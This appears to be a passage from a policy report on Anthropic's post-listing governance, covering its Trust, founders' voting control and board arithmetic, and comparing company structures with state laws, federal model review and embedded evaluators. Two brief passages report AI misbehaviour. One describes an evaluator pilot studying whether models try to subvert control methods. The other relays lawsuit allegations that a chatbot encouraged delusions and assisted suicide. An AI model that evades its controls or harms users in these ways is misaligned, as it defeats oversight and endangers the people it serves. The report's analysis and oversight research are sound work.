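The general vote fills the three board seats that the Trust doesn't control, so in practice the founders fill them. The filing warns that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

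After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, all without general voting rights. Seven technology companies, most of them Anthropic's suppliers, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the listing. Zinner points out that suppliers also have contractual rights, including over when Anthropic can draw financing, but that there is no sign that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

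The employees' stock matters most in a dispute over the Trust's choices. Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. If the board's nominating committee rejects certain choices by the Trust, the employees vote on them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned stock as a tie-breaker.

The nominating committee is not independent of management. Because the Trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, which gives her a say in the Trust's choices. She is a co-founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

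### The trust agreement

The trust agreement is now public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it and the founders' agreement among the exhibits to the October filing. Four days earlier, Bilanz had reported that the Trust's rules were undisclosed.

The lawyers described the agreement's main terms in 2023, before Anthropic rewrote its charter for the listing, so the terms in force today may differ. They listed three ways to make a major amendment. The trustees and stockholders could agree to it, or a supermajority of stockholders could approve it on its own. The trustees and directors could also agree to it, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.

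Trustees answer mainly to one another. According to Zinner, a majority of the trustees appoints new ones after notifying the nominating committee, and trustees can serve any number of one-year terms. The other trustees can remove a colleague by not renewing the appointment.

The Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated purpose rather than particular beneficiaries. Anthropic can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no enforcement role for the people the Trust is supposed to benefit or for any public official. At OpenAI, by contrast, an attorney general can sue the Foundation's directors on the public's behalf.

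The listing may also have changed who can use the failsafe. If the supermajority is counted from the general vote, outside investors can no longer reach it without the founders, because all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of that vote. The founders would need other stockholders too, but few outside investors if employees held enough Class A stock. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Anthropic presented the failsafe in 2023 as a protection for stockholders, but it may now mostly strengthen the founders.

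### Could the Trust stop a release?

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports from the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If managers wanted to release a profitable model that the trustees considered too dangerous, the trustees would have to rely on the directors they elected.

With all seven seats filled, a motion to stop the release passes 4–3 if the four Trust directors vote for it and the other three back management. If one of the four sides with management, the motion fails 3–4. The trustees could replace that director, but perhaps not before the release.

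If one Trust seat is vacant, as it was in October 2026, the vote is 3–3. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei, who leads the managers proposing the release, would therefore decide. Without that rule, a tied motion would normally fail, and the managers could still go ahead with the release. The trustees could win by filling the vacant seat, but they had left it open for months. If their choice were disputed, it could go to the nominating committee and then to the employees.

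The example also assumes that the board gets to vote. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board on such questions. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. OpenAI's structure is clearer on this point, because its Safety and Security Committee has a written power to halt a release.

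### Who can sue after the listing

The listing greatly reduced the amount of stock needed to sue over whether directors have balanced profit and public benefit properly. Anthropic (2026) gave its value as $965 billion after a funding round in May, so the 2% threshold was about $19.3 billion of stock. The $2 million threshold that replaced it on listing was almost 10,000 times lower, equal to about 24,100 shares at the $83 offer price.

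A pension fund or a group of wealthy activists could now bring a case. But stockholders' financial interests are among those directors must balance, so an investor who thinks Anthropic gave up too much profit for safety has the same right to sue as one who thinks it gave up too little. Investors who want more profit may well be more common. Either kind would struggle to win, because the directors' duty is easy to meet.

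### The Trust's part in costly decisions

Anthropic made several decisions in 2026 that affected both safety and its competitive position. It limited the release of its Mythos model, and in February it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. On 30 November, Dario Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The public record does not show what part the Trust played in any of these decisions.

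Narasimhan did not join the board until April, so the Trust had at most three directors on it when the pause commitments ended in February. Their end shows that safety commitments could disappear while the Trust was still filling its seats, but not what a board with a Trust majority would do. The trustees may have objected in private, or they may have agreed that pausing alone would only help less careful competitors.

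The training delay is better evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifice. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the registration statement that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If managers chose the delay themselves, it is weak evidence of whether the Trust could have imposed one. The same problem arises with OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

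Some critics had already judged the company by its conduct. On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

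Anthropic's filing supports part of the charge. Mowshowitz reports that using AI to improve AI is central to Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic has long argued that it can influence safety only by staying at the frontier of AI development. If the trustees accept that argument, they may see no conflict between racing the company's rivals and pursuing its mission, and then their formal power to choose directors would not slow the company down.

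### Insulation from investors

The best case for the Trust is that it protects directors from stockholder pressure to put profit first. In an ordinary company, stockholders can vote out directors who give up a profitable product for the public's sake. At Anthropic, public investors cannot remove the Trust's directors through an ordinary vote, and the trustees who can remove them gain nothing from a higher share price. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis drew a comparison with Twitter, whose directors felt bound to accept Elon Musk's high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a PBC, he noted, could have considered other factors.

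The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried also prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, but his reason is that it limits the independence of the mission's guardians. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper by Fried and Idan Reiter about Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. In 2021 that board refused to renew an Israeli licence, which hurt Unilever's investors. The company's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months, amid boycotts. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the board wanted.

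Fried thinks the stockholders' failsafe will prevent a similar outcome at Anthropic, because trustees who know they can lose their power will back down before a fight. He may be right that this makes the Trust more stable. But a Trust that backs down whenever stockholders strongly object gives the public little protection in the cases Anthropic created it to handle, where safety costs the most. And if the listing has left the founders in control of the failsafe, the trustees will have to avoid provoking the founders instead.

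The founders' position is the hardest part of the structure to reconcile with independent oversight. They control the general vote, fill three board seats and run the company, and one of them sits on the nominating committee. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, according to Rijo. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This weakens their financial motive but doesn't reduce their control, because the Class F vote doesn't depend on how much stock they own.

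Defenders can reply that the founders set up the Trust and accepted a minority of board seats, and that their control keeps out investors who care less about the mission. That argument depends on the founders' continued good judgement. Frazier similarly called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission but also raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

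A more independent Trust would still have to decide what the public benefit requires. Anthropic's charter defines it as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Experts interviewed by ABC News said this gives the company wide leeway in measuring its own success. A trustee could cite the mission to support either delaying a dangerous model or releasing it because it might help cure diseases. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit "becomes costly".

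The suppliers' contracts could make a long pause more expensive. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in its public filing. Even if no investor has a vote, a long pause could reduce the revenue that pays for computing and helps unlock the funding. OpenAI's directors faced a similar dependence in 2023.

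### Anthropic and the four accountability questions

Trustees can demand information from Anthropic, but the company has the right to withhold some of it. The listing gives the public more information, including the trust agreement and regular financial reports, but no right to question the trustees or directors about a particular model.

The board judges management, and the trustees judge most of the board. A court can also judge whether directors balanced their duties, if a stockholder with enough shares sues. Real consequences are possible because the board can dismiss the chief executive and the Trust can replace its four directors. It is uncertain whether those consequences would follow in a dispute with the founders, because the Trust's directors have a majority of only one vote when every board seat is filled and lose it if one of their own seats is vacant.

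At the time of the listing, seven founders and four trustees could together elect the entire board, and the public can't choose or remove any of these people. Anyone can now buy Anthropic's shares, which come with a financial stake and a vote, but the founders can outvote those buyers. People who are affected by the technology but don't own stock get neither the stake nor the vote.

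## How the company structures compare with government control

Many people who distrust the companies' structures would prefer government control, which can take several forms. Under regulation, a legislature writes general rules, companies make their own decisions within them, and an agency or attorney general pursues violations. Under case-by-case approval, officials decide whether a company may release each new model. In a government project, the state develops the AI, using its own staff or contractors. The answers to the four accountability questions differ among these forms.

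| | Who can demand information | Who judges | Who can impose consequences | How voters can reach them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation | Agencies and attorneys general, within the limits of a statute | Enforcers, then courts | Mainly courts, through fines and orders | They elect legislators and, in most states, the attorney general |
| Case-by-case approval | The officials who review each model | The same officials | The same officials, by holding up a release | They elect the president, who appoints senior officials |
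| Government project | Its managers, inspectors general and committees of Congress | The president and Congress | The president can dismiss managers, and Congress can cut funding | They elect both |

All these officials have some connection to voters, unlike Anthropic's trustees. But that connection can be indirect, and nobody can vote on a single AI decision separately from everything else a president does. Between elections, the public relies on legislative hearings, court challenges and disclosure laws such as the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. These channels work best for regulation, because the rules are public before anyone applies them. They would work worst for a government project, because officials would probably classify much of it, and classified records are exempt from information requests.

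### State laws and lawsuits

States did most of the regulating in 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. Companies generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The public can read the frameworks but not the incident reports, which California exempts from its public-records law.

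New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits don't begin until 2028.

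These fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1 million every twelve minutes, according to a filing that Lévesque cites in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026). Publication and incident reporting may still change what companies do, but mostly because regulators, journalists and investors can act on what they learn.

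Lawsuits can cost much more. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. Their central allegation is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

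Meta's settlement in August illustrates what such cases can achieve. Prosecutors in 47 states accused the company of deliberately designing addictive products that it knew harmed children. Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion and to change its products for young users, according to Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026). But the settlement came years after the harm. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told the programme that fines and litigation were no substitute for "rules of the road". Her objection applies even more strongly to AI accidents that nobody could put right afterwards.

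### Federal approval without published rules

The federal government announced a voluntary scheme and then went well beyond it. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. The test of their cyber capabilities is classified. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, quotes a clause that bars interpreting the order as authorizing mandatory licensing.

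The technology industry helped weaken the order. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, and the White House had invited executives to a signing ceremony. It cancelled the event hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Trump signed the shorter version twelve days later, as Lawfare recounts. Unelected executives can still influence decisions made by an elected government, because they have better access to a president than most voters do.

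On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and could not restore them until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, quoted OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

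Just Security, a legal publication, had argued that courts would quickly stop any mandatory approval system without a basis in statute. The administration avoided this problem in two ways. It used export controls, which do have a basis in statute, and Congress exempted decisions under that statute from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court. OpenAI gave in to a request, so there was no order for a court to review.

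According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", in remarks PYMNTS took from Politico. He also said the government had not hired the experts it needed.

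Federal officials showed in June that they could impose consequences within days, something no state attorney general has done with a frontier model. Voters can eventually remove the president responsible, but they cannot tell whether officials had a standard, whether it was sensible, or whether they applied it equally to rival companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration can extract concessions from a company whose revenue depends on its approval. The government's other dispute with Anthropic that year lends the warning some support.

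### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. The contract barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials that AI contracts had to allow "any lawful use". He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February.

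On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports this chronology from the court's opinion.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, and it won one case and lost the other. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" for the company's criticism of the Pentagon's views on the use of AI, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent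 authorised national security work. That decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Hegseth had a good case on democratic grounds, because Congress and an elected president decide what the military may lawfully do, and a supplier's chief executive doesn't normally get to restrict that further. But one of the disputed uses was surveillance of the citizens who are supposed to hold the government to account, and they may have reason to welcome a company that can refuse. A government project would have no outside supplier able to refuse.

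The courts also made officials defend their reasons before judges who didn't work for them, and the judges published their conclusions, including a dissent. Neither company's structure gives the public this kind of review, and nobody outside OpenAI can read a comparable explanation of who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The critics' case

In a report for AI Now, Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation, so the comparison is a rough test of whether a special structure changes a company's behaviour. Lévesque concludes that all three ultimately resolve tensions between mission and profit "in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the cost of building AI, which forces each company to keep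 raising money whatever its charter requires.

Lévesque's conclusion seems too sweeping for 2026, and three companies competing for the same customers, staff and capital are a small sample. OpenAI gave up a planned release, and Anthropic risked its defence business over two contract terms. Lévesque could fairly answer that neither decision is known to have resulted from the company's governance structure. The managers of an ordinary corporation could have made the same decisions, perhaps to protect its reputation.

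Lévesque's *Coming Soon* (2026) proposes remedies that don't depend on the companies' good intentions. Its abstract names shareholder activism and the stricter disclosure duties that securities law places on listed companies. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) develops the second idea by examining which AI risks are already "material", meaning important enough to investors that a company must disclose them. Regulators and courts can enforce that duty, so it is stronger than a promise to be open. But it protects people as investors, so a company might not have to disclose a risk that endangers outsiders but would barely affect its finances. At Anthropic, the founders' control of the general vote would also be an obstacle to shareholder activism.

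Some critics want to take development away from the companies altogether. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) for a US government project, partly because he thought an established chain of command, rather than a start-up's chief executive, should control superintelligence. The white paper *Public AI* (2024) supports a different kind of public role, treating AI as common infrastructure, and warns that the high cost of development is concentrating power. Kak also objects to letting technology executives settle "fundamentally social and political questions", but she calls for rules, not a state-run developer.

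The usual objection to a single national project, made by the research organisation Forethought in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), is that it would concentrate power even more. With several private developers, customers and staff can leave one for another, and the government can regulate all of them from outside. If the government were the only developer, the same administration would build the system, decide whether it was safe and choose how to use it. Secrecy would make this worse, and the unpublished testing framework suggests that officials would readily keep the project secret.

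Advocates of government control can reply that power is already concentrated, since eleven people could elect Anthropic's whole board at the time of its listing. Congress can at least summon a government project's managers and cut its funding. This argument is stronger for public infrastructure, which several institutions could run in the open, than for a classified military programme, where few members of Congress would know enough to ask the right questions and voters would know even less.

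### Whether private rules bind faster than law

Defenders of the company structures can argue that companies are able to act sooner than governments. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release now. Directors can also respond to a danger that legislators have not yet heard of. Anthropic delayed training without a bill, a hearing or a court order.

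Companies can undo their own rules just as quickly. Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development in February 2026, and no outsider had to agree. A legislature would have had to repeal a statute in public. The June export controls also weaken the contrast in speed, because officials acted within days once they wanted to. They were fast partly because they skipped steps that slow lawmaking, such as publishing criteria and allowing objections.

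Some of this gap could close. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said after the summer's AI agent incidents that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and a clear plan for the government's response, and wanted all three in place before the next incident. An agency with those powers could act quickly without having to make up its standards during a crisis. Until one exists, company rules are faster than government action only when the company's leaders want to use them.

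### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have recently let outsiders check their work. In September 2026 Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has since given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to be "publicly accountable" but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. METR therefore sees the evidence and publishes its conclusions.

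Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, METR freely published its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it didn't want confidential details to help its competitors move faster.

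METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This is a valuable protection for readers, but they still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself said often had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's version is narrower. In November it announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access", to study whether models try to subvert the methods for controlling them. It also secured the right to explain the limits on its work publicly, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal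 alignment tests.

Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge but welcomed it as work that OpenAI had accepted voluntarily.

METR differs from a bank supervisor, which a bank cannot expel. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, as the blogger Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges also objected that METR was understaffed and too close to the industry, because it worked from a research centre that hosted some AI companies' staff. METR had disclosed those ties itself.

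Evaluators can demand information within the terms a company accepts, and they can judge the company publicly, which OpenAI's committee rarely does. But they can't impose consequences, and the public doesn't choose the evaluators. The Illinois audits could partly fix this weakness by making outside scrutiny a legal duty that a company can't end. Much will depend on who picks and pays the auditors and how much of their findings the public can see.

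### Replacing public accountability or supplementing it

Hardly anyone in this debate openly claims that company structures can replace public accountability. Toner and McCauley once hoped they could come close to doing so, but they now want governments to regulate AI, as does the OpenAI board that replaced theirs. The James Madison Institute argues against government pre-approval, but someone can oppose licensing and still favour liability or disclosure laws, so its argument does not amount to an endorsement of the companies' boards.

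The weaker claim is that the structures supplement public accountability by catching problems that officials would miss or reach too late. The companies' public statements fit this claim, although Anthropic goes a little further when it presents evaluators' access as a form of public accountability. Not For Private Gain also relies on the weaker claim when it asks attorneys general to enforce the OpenAI Foundation's duties. Lévesque's finding that structure alone does not bind a company counts against replacing public accountability, but it is compatible with a structure backed by outside enforcement, which is close to what she proposes.

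A company's governance structure can also replace a public regulator by default, even if its designers never claimed that it could. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the June order "is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans", in a statement quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, and he called on Congress to act. As long as Congress does not act and the federal testing framework stays secret, a company's own directors may be the only people with a published power to stop a dangerous release.

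A supplement might even delay the law it is supposed to support, if legislators conclude that the companies are already handling the problem. Gyges similarly thought the METR arrangement looked like "an attempt to evade oversight". There is little evidence of such a motive, and evaluators' reports could just as well give legislators reasons to act. The risk of delay is smaller where public officials can use the private structure themselves, as California's attorney general can at OpenAI but no official can at Anthropic.
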